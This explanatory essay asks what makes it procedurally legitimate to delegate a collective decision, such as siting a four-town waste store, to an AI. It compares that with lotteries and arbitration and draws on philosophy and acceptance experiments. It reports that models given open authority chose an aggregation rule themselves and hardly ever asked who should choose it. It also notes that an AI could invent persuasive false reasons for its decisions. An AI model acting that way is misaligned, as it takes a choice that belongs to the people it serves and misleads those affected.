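# What makes delegating a collective decision to an AI procedurally legitimate

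## What does it mean for a decision procedure to be legitimate?

A collective decision is a choice that binds everyone in a group, including those who opposed it. Groups usually reach such decisions by talking and voting. When that fails, they sometimes hand the choice to an outsider or a device, such as an arbitrator, a panel of strangers or a coin, and the losers often go along with the result even though they dislike it. Philosophers have long asked what gives such a procedure the right to bind people, and social scientists have asked why people go along with it. Both questions now apply to AI, because language models (AI systems that learn from text to read and write ordinary language) can read every side's arguments and give a verdict with reasons.

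Suppose four towns need one permanent store for their waste. All four would benefit from it, but none wants it inside its own boundary. Voting doesn't help much, because any three towns can outvote the fourth and each council knows that its town may be the fourth. They could instead hold a lottery to choose the site, with probabilities they fix in advance. They could convene a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected residents who study the question and decide it. They could go to arbitration and promise to obey a third party's ruling. Or they could give an AI the surveys, the maps and each town's submission, and build the store on the site it chooses.

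Each of these is a delegation because the towns hand over the choice itself and are bound by the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for assigning tasks to AI agents, treats the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as part of delegation. For the towns, authority matters first. Once they have delegated, a council that considers the verdict and then chooses another site has broken the arrangement.

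All advanced democracies delegate constitutional adjudication, central banking, criminal prosecution and much technical administration, according to the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, cited in Moravcsik and Sangiovanni's *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*. But they attach conditions when they delegate. In the United States, as Caputo's *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) explains, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and must be explicit when it hands over a question of major importance, and courts check that the agency gave its true reasons and looked at the whole record. So the fact that the towns would no longer be choosing for themselves is, by itself, a weak objection to an AI. The terms of the delegation and the kind of entity that receives it matter more.

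### Informing, recommending and binding

An AI can inform a group's decision, or recommend one, without making it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that informs. An AI interviewer asked people about their working lives, and a display then showed how strongly each of them would probably support a policy, next to recordings of their own experiences. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) describes a system that recommends. WindGISKI, a German pilot project, combines geographical and social data to propose sites for wind turbines. The problem is much like the towns' own, because the neighbours carry the burden while everybody else gets the electricity. Politicians still choose the site. If the AI's decision were binding, they would not, and only that case raises the question of whether the people who lose by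 an AI's decision are obliged to accept it.

People drift from treating an AI's output as a recommendation to treating it as binding, even when the formal distinction is clear. Suggestions from an AI can shift what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep the final approval, according to earlier research cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains the drift with the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is control in practice. Real authority goes to whoever holds the information and the initiative, so an AI that draws up the list of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers still formally approve the decisions.

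European law has already had to address whether a score used in a decision is only advice. Schufa, a German credit agency, gives banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay, and the bank then grants or refuses the loan. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the view that Schufa only advises. In passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and warned that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk circumventing the rule on automated decisions. Arbitration raises the same problem, but the line is harder to draw. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could tell how much reliance is too much.

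A workable test for the towns is whether their councils could depart from the AI's proposal and ever would. If they couldn't or never would, the proposal is binding in practice, whatever it is called. That is arguably worse than openly delegating the decision, because nobody has agreed to let the AI decide.

### The right to bind and the belief in it

The word "legitimate" has two senses that are often confused, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls descriptive and normative. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate when it meets some standard that justifies its power, whatever people believe. Procedural legitimacy in the normative sense is a procedure's right to bind people because of how it decides. Acceptance,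 meaning people's willingness to go along, belongs to the descriptive sense, as does what political scientists call losers' consent, which is acceptance by those who wanted a different outcome.

According to the philosopher Joseph Raz, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person already has, rather than adding to them. Suppose that the losing town objected to the store because of its river. If the verdict is only good advice, the council can weigh the river again on the morning the lorries arrive. A binding verdict rules this out, because the objection has already been considered. Some philosophers hold that a legitimate authority can be permitted to issue commands which nobody has a duty to obey. That weaker kind of legitimacy would be of little use to the towns, because one of them has to accept the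 store.

Either sort of legitimacy can exist without the other. Suppose the towns draw lots, but a clerk has secretly left his own town's ball out of the drum. Nobody finds out, and everyone, including the losing town, accepts the result. The draw still has no right to bind the loser, and if the truth came out, nobody would expect the town to keep its word. Now suppose the draw is honest, but a false rumour of cheating leads to a blockade of the site. The draw still has the right to bind the loser, even though it is no longer accepted. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the corresponding point about governments: the public may not know about good governance and may fail to notice bad governance.

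Experiments on whether people accept an AI's decision therefore cannot settle whether the AI was entitled to make it.

The political theorist David Beetham took a middle position. He held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people under it, which is different from their believing it legitimate. The rigged draw fails this test because the towns believe that every ball belongs in the drum. The test is practical because one can ask what standards the towns hold and check the procedure against them without first settling moral philosophy. It is harder to apply to AI because the standards may not exist yet. Engel points out that human brains are at least as opaque as language models, but that people have thousands of years of experience with human decision-makers and nothing comparable with machines.

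### Cake, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) distinguished three cases that differ in how far a good procedure justifies its result. What an AI could contribute depends heavily on which of these cases the waste store resembles.

Suppose several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece, that person will cut it equally to get as large a piece as possible. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice because there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. He thought such cases were rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical interest.

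A criminal trial has an independent standard too, because the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees that result, so a court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent man. This is imperfect procedural justice, and we can ask only that the procedure usually reaches the right verdict.

In the third case there is no independent standard. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, then the final distribution of money is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, and he adds that somebody must actually carry out the procedure. We cannot defend a distribution by saying that fair bets could have produced it, since they could have produced almost any distribution.

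The condition rules out using an AI model to interview the residents of all four towns, predict which site a citizens' assembly would have chosen, and announce that site as the decision. Even an excellent prediction could show only that an assembly could have chosen the site, or probably would have. If the result's fairness comes from actually holding the assembly, predicting the assembly's choice does not make the result fair.

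Choosing a site for the waste store looks partly like a trial. Either the rock under a site will hold the waste or it won't, so a procedure that ignored the geology would be a bad one however fair it was to the councils. But suppose three of the four sites are safe. There may be no further fact about which of those three towns ought to have the store. Rawls calls this mixture quasi-pure procedural justice, though he coined the term for legislation. On his account, a law is just if it lies within the range that the principles of justice allow and the legislature has in fact enacted it in an authorised way. On that model, evidence determines which sites are acceptable, and a fair procedure that somebody actually carries out picks one of them.

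That seems the best reading, but the towns may well disagree. One will say that it already has the region's landfill and has done its share. Another will say that it is the poorest, or that its school is closest to the site. Each is claiming that there is an independent standard for choosing among the safe sites and that this standard favours it. If any such claim is right, a lottery ignores relevant information, and a well-informed decider has an advantage over it. If all of them fail, an AI's skill at weighing considerations doesn't help at this stage, because there is nothing left to weigh, and a lottery does just as well. The case for an AI over a lottery therefore depends heavily on how much of the dispute has a better and a worse answer, which the towns also dispute.

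### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists divide the sources of legitimacy differently, by stage. *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?* (Schmidt, 2019) sets out their terms, which come from debates about the European Union. Input legitimacy, in Scharpf's account, comes from people taking part in the decision and from those who govern responding to what people want. Output legitimacy, also Scharpf's term, comes from policies that work and serve the common good. Throughput legitimacy, which Schmidt added, depends on whether the process in between is competent, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open.

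Schmidt does not give participation, results and process equal weight. On her account, good results can make up for little participation, and the reverse, but even the best process cannot make up for a lack of either, while a corrupt or biased process can undermine both. This is mostly compatible with Rawls's view that running a fair bet properly is enough, because his gamblers have chosen to play and so have already participated. A faultless draw among towns that never agreed to enter would lack that participation, as would a faultless AI deciding for people who never agreed to its use, so the question of authorisation cannot be left to the engineers.

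The sources of legitimacy are harder to tell apart in people's motives than to define. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money by tedious work and paid a 30% tax that went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with a system that gave them some influence, and they paid more for systems that offered more influence. Most participants also believed, correctly, that other people would favour recipients they themselves found acceptable. Engel and his co-authors concluded that participants wanted input mainly as a means of sending the money where they wanted it to go. Likewise, a town that demands a voice in the siting decision may value the voice itself, or may want the store built somewhere else.

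### A formula and a language model

The term "AI" covers very different kinds of decision-makers. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes algorithms whose instructions specify what to do in every condition from algorithms that learn from data and, in effect, write their own instructions. A formula such as "choose the safe site with the fewest residents within five kilometres" is the first kind, and any council can apply it with a map and get the same answer. A language model is the second kind. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and no one can tell from inspecting its internals which considerations will determine its answer.

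In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) two people's ratings of five options and asked for one joint choice. At least two respectable rules could settle it. One picks the option with the largest sum of ratings, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, the first person rated option C at 1 and the second rated it at 9, while both rated option D at 4. The first rule picks C, by 10 to 8, and the second picks D, by 4 to 1. Disputes over where to site a facility involve a similar choice between the least total harm and the least harm to whoever comes off worst.

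When Du told the models which rule to apply, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. Their choices differed when Du instead authorised them to choose a reasonable way of combining the ratings. On invented ratings where the two rules conflicted, GPT and Qwen chose the option with the largest sum in about 80% of cases and Claude in 53%. In a separate test with no rule specified, repeating an identical request changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. When the request left open who should choose the rule, the models settled on one option in more than 90% of cases and hardly ever replied with a question about who should choose.

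These were small tasks with two people and numerical ratings, and other models may be more consistent. But even a model that always favoured the largest sum of ratings would be applying a rule that the two people had not chosen. Four towns that agree to "let the AI decide" on a site also delegate the choice of a rule, probably without meaning to. They can keep that choice by agreeing on a rule themselves, writing it down, and having the model only apply it.

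## Why do people accept decisions that go against them, and do they accept them from an AI?

Suppose the four towns have agreed on a rule, an AI has applied it, and one town has to take the store. Its council must explain the decision to residents who hate it, and whether the lorries get through will depend partly on whether those residents go along with it. Social psychologists have studied this kind of acceptance for half a century, mostly in cases where judges, police officers and managers made the decisions. Their work suggests what an AI would have to offer the losing town, but it leaves real doubt about how much any procedure can do for people who have lost.

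### Having a say

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker started this line of research with *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished the control that parties to a dispute have over what the decider hears, such as evidence and arguments (process control), from control over the outcome (decision control). Parties who negotiate keep both. They give up most of both when a judge investigates the case as well as ruling on it. In an adversarial trial, they give up decision control but keep process control, because each side presents its own case.

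Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues staged disputes in the laboratory to see which procedure people thought fairer. In one experiment, students played a business game, were accused of spying on their competitors, and went through either an adversarial or an inquisitorial trial. Students rated the adversarial trial as fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker explained this by arguing that people want to present their own case because they expect this to lead to a fair result.

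On this account, the towns lose no more control by giving the siting decision to an AI than by giving it to an arbitrator, since they give up decision control either way. Process control is what matters, and they keep it if each council writes its own submission, hires its own geologist and answers what the others have said, but not if the AI works only from surveys and maps that somebody else has chosen.

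Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, thought that people care about more than control. In a 1980 essay he proposed six rules by which they judge a procedure:

- **Consistency:** it treats everybody alike and stays the same from one occasion to the next.
- **Bias suppression:** the decider has no stake in the result and has not made up his or her mind beforehand.
- **Accuracy:** it uses good information.
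- **Correctability:** somebody can change or reverse a mistaken decision.
- **Representativeness:** it takes account of the concerns of every group that the decision affects.
- **Ethicality:** it does not offend ordinary moral standards, for example by deceiving people or spying on them.

Leventhal meant these rules as hypotheses about what people notice, and he expected the weight of each to vary from case to case. An AI could do well on some and badly on others. It has no house near any of the four sites to bias its choice, but the language models that Du tested sometimes changed their choice when given the same request twice, which clearly violates the consistency rule.

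Tom Tyler studied the question outside the laboratory. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later, and published the results in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and whether they felt a duty to obey the police and the courts. In the first round, 652 had recently dealt with the police or a court, and Tyler asked them what had happened. Their view of the authorities depended more on how fairly they thought the officer or judge had acted than on whether they had got the result they wanted. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to obey the law, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught.

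Tyler later reduced what people look for to four things. They want voice, which is a chance to tell their side before the decision, and neutrality, which means the decider applies the same rules to everyone and goes by the facts. They also want respect for themselves and their rights, and a decider they can trust to sincerely try to do right by them.

The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind argued that how people are treated during a decision matters because it tells them where they stand in their group. A judge who listens carefully shows the person in front of her that he counts. It isn't obvious that a machine can show this. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) suggests that people might regard an algorithm as neutral and free of personal bias, but might also feel that a program which handles their case as one more data point has not treated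 them with dignity.

If people want a hearing only because it might improve the result, as Thibaut and Walker thought, a hearing that cannot change anything should be worthless to them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a target to reach. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did. So influence over the result explains only part of why people value a hearing.

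This result should make the towns a little uneasy, because an AI could easily hear out every resident of the losing town, for as long as they liked, after it had already chosen the site. If the experiment is a guide, some of them would then resent the decision less, even though hearing them out would give the procedure no more right to bind them.

### Having won

In Tyler's Chicago study, the same people reported both their result and how fairly the authorities had acted, so winning may have made them remember the process as fairer. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning wins and losses at random.

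Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) did this in *AI Resource Allocation*, with a supposed AI as the decider. The researchers told 929 adults in Germany that they would test an allocation system with 40 other people, though neither the other people nor the AI existed. The system allocated work tasks, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places in turn. Participants stated what they wanted in each case. The system gave them what they wanted in two cases, chosen at random, and something else in the other two.

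Winners and losers disagreed about how fair the procedure was, even though they had all gone through the same one. On a five-point scale, winners rated its fairness 0.83 points higher than losers did. They also rated the fairness of the result 1.44 points higher, their trust in the AI 0.65 points higher and their acceptance of the decision 0.69 points higher. Outcome favourability, meaning how far a decision gives a person what they wanted, was the strongest predictor of every reaction the researchers measured. The study had no human decider for comparison, so we can't tell from the results whether people are more self-interested in judging machines than in judging officials.

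There is good evidence that people judge officials in much the same way. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Persson, Gilljam and Lindholm ran many experiments on political decisions by human authorities, some with invented scenarios and some in the field. They agreed with Tyler that people accept decisions more readily when they think the process was fair. But they found that whether the outcome favoured people had by far the strongest influence, and that governments can do little to raise acceptance by changing the procedures they control.

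People may even want a voice mainly to affect the result. Christoph Engel, Luigi Mittone and a colleague concluded this from a tax experiment in which participants paid for influence over which organisation received their taxes. Engel describes three rules that gave participants different amounts of influence. Under one, the most popular organisation took all the money; under another, the three most popular shared it; and under the third, each organisation's share grew with its votes, so every vote moved some money. The more influence participants had, the more honestly they paid their taxes. If they valued influence as a way to steer the money, they may have paid honestly for the same reason, so the result may be weaker evidence than it seems that having a say makes people comply.

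The experiment doesn't quite settle whether a losing town would accept the decision, because it shows only what people will pay for before a decision is made. Engel's own summary of research on why people obey the law puts most weight on how the administration or the courts have treated them or somebody close to them. People's satisfaction with a single decision may depend mostly on the result, while their general willingness to obey an authority may build up from many experiences of how it behaves. An AI that decides one case for four towns would have no such history with them.

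Losers are also worth studying separately. Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld reviewed dozens of studies in 1996 and found that a fair procedure makes the most difference to people who get a bad result. Winners tend to be content either way. In the siting dispute, three of the four towns will win whatever the procedure, so a poll across all four would probably show a comfortable majority in favour of the decision. A rule of always giving the waste to the smallest town might do best in such a poll, because it would leave the fewest people on the losing side. Esch and colleagues see a similar danger in their own results: designers who aim for the most favourable average outcome may serve the majority and neglect everybody else.

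### Proposing a site and imposing one

Most research on AI deciders examines whether people like them less than human ones. The answer depends a good deal on whether the AI makes the final decision.

In an early experiment, in April 2019, 572 members of a German online panel read about the European Union's annual budget. All saw the same pie chart of spending. One group read about the usual process, in which politicians decide. Another read that an AI would decide alone, and a third that an AI would make proposals which politicians would then pass. On five-point scales, participants rated the AI that decided alone lower than the politicians on every measure. The gap was 0.49 points on whether citizens had a chance to take part, 0.35 on the fairness of the process, 0.22 on whether the budget would achieve its goals and 0.35 on whether participants accepted and agreed with the decision. When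 the AI made proposals and politicians passed them, the only detectable difference from politicians alone was on citizens' chance to take part, which scored 0.26 points lower.

Everyone saw the same budget, so different results can't explain these gaps. But the study is now mainly of historical interest. Few of its participants can have used a language model, and the text they read did not explain how the AI would decide what was best.

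Lünich and colleagues adapted the same questions to the siting of wind turbines, which is much closer to the towns' problem. In the summer of 2022, they surveyed 1,205 people in Germany, who each read about one of two procedures. In one, an AI proposed sites using technical data, local demographics and figures on how far residents accepted wind power. In the other, a citizens' council selected the areas. A regional authority made the final decision in both cases.

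The AI procedure scored 0.23 points lower on participation, again on a five-point scale. The researchers found no detectable difference in ratings of the fairness of the process, the likely success of the policy or acceptance of the decision. That's a rather good result for the AI, because the human procedure had the advantage of a citizens' council, which few planning processes include. But the result is hard to interpret, because the two procedures also differed in how residents took part. The experiment also tested only AI assistance, so no participant read about an AI whose choice of site was final.

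The researchers also told half of the participants that energy had become a matter of national security, to test whether a sense of emergency would make people more willing to rely on an AI. This had no detectable effect. People who already liked wind turbines were more willing to accept the decision. On a standardised scale, this link was 0.63, while the effect of the choice between AI and council was about 0.02. They also thought the process fairer (0.41), whichever process they had read about. These links are correlations, whereas the study by Esch and colleagues assigned wins and losses at random, but the findings are consistent.

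In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (*Democracy by algorithm?*, 2025) surveyed 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan about AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions and "AI or robots" that take decisions for politicians. Respondents rated each idea from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). In the UK, average support was 2.12 for AI that helps and 1.40 for AI that decides, and nearly four in five respondents gave the second idea the lowest score. In Japan, the averages were 2.48 and 2.21, so people there were cautious about both ideas and made a much smaller distinction between them.

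British graduates were more supportive of AI assistance than other people were, and less supportive of AI decisions. This counts against the idea that people oppose delegation only because they are unfamiliar with technology, although in both countries people who felt they knew how AI could help them were more supportive of both uses. In the UK, people who trusted the government more were more likely to support AI assistance, but not AI decisions.

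However, the survey's questions were not about any particular decision. Lünich and colleagues mention a German survey in which only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. But their own participants, who considered a concrete problem, judged the AI procedure almost as favourably as the council. A Briton who rejects replacing politicians with robots might still prefer an AI to the three other towns' councillors.

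Hermstrüwer and Langenbach made the most careful comparison of assistance and delegation. They described decisions about police patrols, school admissions and refugee placement to 1,598 people in the United States, and varied how much of the work an algorithm did. Participants rated the procedure on a seven-point scale without learning its result, so their answers could not depend on whether the result was favourable.

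| Procedure | Average fairness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| A human decides, with the algorithm's assessment and always with his or her own | 5.20 |
| A human decides alone | 4.89 |
| A human decides, usually on the algorithm's assessment alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm decides and no human can override it | 4.64 |

The binding algorithm scored lowest, but only a quarter of a point below the human who decided alone, and still above the middle of the scale. The British survey, by contrast, found outright rejection. This study's participants came from an online marketplace for paid tasks, and nearly two thirds were men, so they may have been more favorable to computers than most people.

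They disliked the binding algorithm for reasons other than its expected mistakes. They thought it was about as accurate as a human, and their lower opinion of its fairness hardly changed when the researchers controlled for expected accuracy. If that holds more widely, proving that an AI chooses better sites than people do would not remove the objection.

The third row of the table is more worrying, because participants gave almost the same rating to a human who usually just follows the algorithm as to one who does all the work. They seem to have given credit for the human's power to intervene, even though the human seldom examined the case. An authority that wanted people to accept an AI's decisions could therefore have an official sign them. The official would have formal authority while the AI held the real authority, and the residents of the losing town would be content with a safeguard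 that did very little.

### Telling the losers why

An authority can also try to make its decisions more acceptable by explaining them. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read official decisions about a refugee's request to move, a child's daycare place and a student's application for a master's course. Half saw letters signed by a human, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

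The letters also gave different kinds of reasons. In the daycare case, a mother learned that there was no place for her daughter. Some versions of the letter gave no reason. Others said only that the office had followed the applicable regulations, or listed the general criteria it used. The most specific versions gave a reason from her own case, such as that the centres she had named were full, or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

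Automated decisions seemed less fair than human ones, whatever the letter said about the reasons. The gap was at least 0.47 points on a seven-point scale when the letter gave no reasons or only general ones, and about 0.2 points when it explained the individual case. With an individual explanation, the gap practically disappeared for the student's application but remained at roughly 0.3 points for the daycare place.

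Explaining the decision affected its fairness rating more than whether a human or an automated system made it. Naming the specific cause raised the rating of an automated decision by about 1.2 points and that of a human decision by about 0.8. By the researchers' estimates, an automated decision with this kind of explanation seemed roughly 0.6 points fairer than a human decision with none, and about 0.3 points fairer than a human decision that listed only the general criteria. The losing town might therefore find a specific explanation from an AI easier to accept than a signed letter from a ministry that explained nothing.

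This does not conflict with the clear evidence Esch and colleagues found that transparency made no difference. As they note, they explained how the system decides, not why it reached a particular result. One group of participants learned nothing about how the AI worked, another read a short list of the factors it weighed, and a third read a long description with a diagram of a neural network and a table of what other participants wanted. None of this told people why they personally had not got the garden or the kindergarten place. The descriptions also did not help the losers any more than the winners. A council that published the AI's technical documentation and expected the losing town to calm down would probably be disappointed.

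Individual reasons are harder to give in the siting dispute than in a daycare office. If the AI ruled out a site because water runs through the rock, it can give that reason. If three sites are equally safe and nothing else separates them, the only true answer to "why us?" may be the rule that the towns adopted, but a language model could easily make up another answer that sounds persuasive.

That risk is serious because people responded to the form of an explanation as well as to its content. The sentence about following the applicable regulations gave the mother no information, but on average it raised the perceived fairness of human decisions by about 0.4 points and of automated ones by about 0.3.

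Fulay and colleagues studied people on the losing side of a vote. They assigned 181 people in the United States to four groups. One group had a 45-minute interview with an AI about their lives and opinions, one explored a display of other people's views and experiences, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals about work, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Those who had the display explored it after each vote, before seeing the result. The announced result always went against the participant. The AI conducted the interviews and estimated people's positions, but it did not make the decisions, which the announcements attributed to a majority vote.

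Among people who had not had the interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how it came about by 0.77, both large effects for an experiment of this kind. It raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be close to zero. The display did not change what people thought of the policies, so they trusted the decision more while still disagreeing with it, as losers' consent requires.

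The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, so a machine can apparently provide something like the voice Tyler describes. Participants had also agreed that other people could listen to their recordings, however, so they may have felt heard by those people and not by the AI. The interview did not detectably increase trust. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the display, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had also been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and took the loss harder. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues described a similar "frustration effect", in which a chance to speak makes an unfair result feel worse. One participant who had been interviewed said of a vote, "When it went my way... they must have listened", and added that they would not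 feel this after a loss.

This experiment is an awkward model for the towns. The researchers decided in advance that every participant would lose, and they selected the people in the display so that the average opinion matched the result they were going to announce. They had a sound scientific reason, since they wanted to study people who lost, but the display therefore increased trust in votes whose results were fixed. A council that had fixed a vote could use such a display to the same effect.

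### What a vignette leaves out

Several of these studies test an AI whose decisions are binding. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested a binding algorithm, Henning and Langenbach tested automated letters, Esch and colleagues tested an allocation system, and the budget experiment included an AI that decided alone. Pickering and colleagues asked about a binding AI in a survey. Lünich and colleagues and Fulay and colleagues tested only AI assistance. But most of the people who judged a binding AI had no stake in its decision. They read about somebody else's daycare place or a police patrol in an unnamed city. Only Esch and colleagues had participants lose out from an AI's decision about themselves, and those participants knew they would never have to live with it.

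Vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases, are useful for comparing procedures because everything else can stay the same, but they are a poor way to find out how many people would accept a real decision. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which half of the respondents accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of their homes. Even in the daycare vignette, parents judged the refusal about 0.15 points more harshly than people without children did, although they had only been reminded of a problem they might have had.

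Saying that you accept a decision is also different from complying with it. A resident who ticks "I accept the decision" may still join a lawsuit two years later, after seeing the building site or the new value of his house. People also often put up with arrangements they would have rejected in a survey. Engel notes that traffic lights replaced policemen at crossroads long ago, and that tax offices let software pick out suspicious returns for audit. We therefore can't conclude from the British survey that people would disobey an AI, or from the wind-power experiment that they would obey one.

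A better test would use real but modest disputes between groups that have to go on dealing with each other, such as which of several villages loses its bus stop. An AI would settle half of the disputes, and a human arbitrator with the same evidence and the same duty to give reasons would settle the rest. The researchers would then count how many of the losers appealed, refused to cooperate or declined to use the same procedure again.

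## What makes a lottery fair, and why do people often refuse one?

A lottery gives the losing town no hearing before the decision and no explanation after it, so it does poorly by several of the standards that Leventhal and Tyler proposed. Yet authorities have used lotteries to allocate places at medical schools and treatments for COVID-19, among other things (*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning*, 2024). It also seems fairer for the four towns to draw lots than for the biggest of them to choose. Philosophers disagree about why, and an AI could be fair in some of the ways they describe but not in others.

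### Equal claims and equal chances

Suppose a doctor has one kidney and two patients, one of them her friend, who need it equally and would benefit equally. If only total benefit matters, as utilitarians hold, giving the kidney to her friend is no worse than tossing a coin. John Broome (1984) argued in *Selecting people randomly* that a utilitarian approach is inadequate for deciding when fairness requires a random choice.

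Broome's own answer relies on claims, which are reasons to give somebody a good because we owe it to that person, and not merely because it would do a lot of good. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness on this theory is purely comparative, so it requires us to treat equal claims equally but not to satisfy them. It would therefore be perfectly fair to give the kidney to nobody. Broome doesn't recommend this, because fairness is only one consideration and wasting a kidney would be terrible. A coin toss is second best. It leaves the patients with unequal results but gives them equal chances, which they wouldn't have if the doctor simply picked one of them.

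The towns are in a similar position. Each has a claim not to host the waste store. They could treat these claims perfectly equally by building no store and each keeping its own waste. If that is too dangerous or expensive, a draw is the fairest option left.

Broome thinks that when claims differ in strength, chances should differ in proportion. Suppose three towns have safe sites, so two of them will be spared. If their claims to be spared are equal, each should have a two-thirds chance. If the town that already has the landfill has a claim a quarter stronger than each of the others, its chance should be about 77% and theirs about 62%. If its claim is twice as strong, it should be spared for certain and the other two should toss a coin.

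A town with better rock has just as strong a claim to be spared as the others. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, quotes a similar example from Broome. Somebody must go on a mission that will probably kill her, and one candidate has talents that make the mission more likely to succeed. It may be right to send her, but Broome finds it plausible that this would be unfair to her, and that fairness requires a draw among all the candidates. The town with the safest site could make the same complaint. The others may be right to put the store there, but they would be making the town bear the burden because of its geology.

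Most philosophers who write about lotteries would use them only to break ties. Brad Hooker imagines a medicine that could save one person's life or another person's little finger. If a life matters a thousand times as much as a finger, Broome's theory seems to give the finger about one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk. Broome can reply that saving the life matters more than the slight unfairness of skipping the draw. This reply avoids the absurd result, but it also means that the towns could use his theory to work out what would be fair and still not know what to do.

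### Keeping reasons out

The political theorist Jon Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, emphasized the limits of reason more. He connected lotteries with indeterminacy, which arises when a choice matters a lot but the arguments on each side are equally strong or can't be compared. Since reasons can't settle such a choice, we might as well make it at random.

Elster's other argument was that if people know in advance who will get what, some will waste effort exploiting that knowledge. Under a rule that favours the site with the fewest neighbours, for instance, a council could make its own site less likely to be chosen by approving a housing estate beside it. It would gain nothing from this under an even draw. But Elster also noted that uncertainty prevents long-term planning, and none of the towns could sensibly plan for the land around its site until the draw was over.

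Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, argued that indeterminacy, incentives and fairness all justify lotteries in the same way, because a lottery lets people decide without using any reasons. Stone calls this its sanitizing effect, since it keeps out bad reasons such as bribes, old grudges and family ties. But a lottery also keeps out good reasons, which is why hardly anyone wants to replace elections with coin flips. The philosopher David Estlund makes this point against people who think fairness is all that matters in a democracy.

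According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* recommends a lottery when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good reasons it keeps out. This test would clearly rule out a draw among all four sites if one sat on porous rock. It would easily allow a draw among three equally good sites, since there would be no good reason to choose one over another.

Stone also rejects the idea that a chance is a substitute for the good itself. If it were, he argues, we should give bigger chances to the people who end up without the kidney, to make up for their loss. But we can't, because we don't know who they are until after the draw. This objection works against treating chances as compensation, but less well against the simpler idea that people with equal claims should have equal odds.

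### The 1969 draft lottery

A lottery usually both keeps out bad reasons and gives people equal chances, but it can do one without the other, as the United States draft lottery did during the Vietnam War. On 1 December 1969, officials drew 366 capsules by hand from a glass jar. Each capsule contained a date, and men born on the dates drawn first would be drafted first. The government eventually called up men whose birthdays were among the first 195 drawn.

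The officials had filled a box with the capsules month by month and mixed them poorly, so dates late in the year tended to come out early. Of the 31 dates in December, 26 were among the first 195 drawn, while thorough mixing would have put about 17 there on average. Elster, who calls this the 1970 lottery after the year of the call-up, also mentions a stranger draw in 1940, in which none of the serial numbers between 300 and 600, out of 9,000 in total, came up in the first 2,400 draws. With proper mixing, the probability of this would have been less than one in 10<sup>41</sup>.

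The draft lottery was more likely to pick men born in December, though nobody had planned this. As far as anyone knew beforehand, every date had the same chance, so the lottery kept out favouritism, as Stone's account requires. But the government had promised equal chances to men with equal claims, and the lottery did not provide them. Elster suggests that people may see a draw as fair if, as far as they know, all outcomes are equally likely. In this case, that held only until statisticians looked at the results. For the next lottery, officials used tables of random numbers to set the order in which they loaded the capsules, and Elster says that this one finally got it right.

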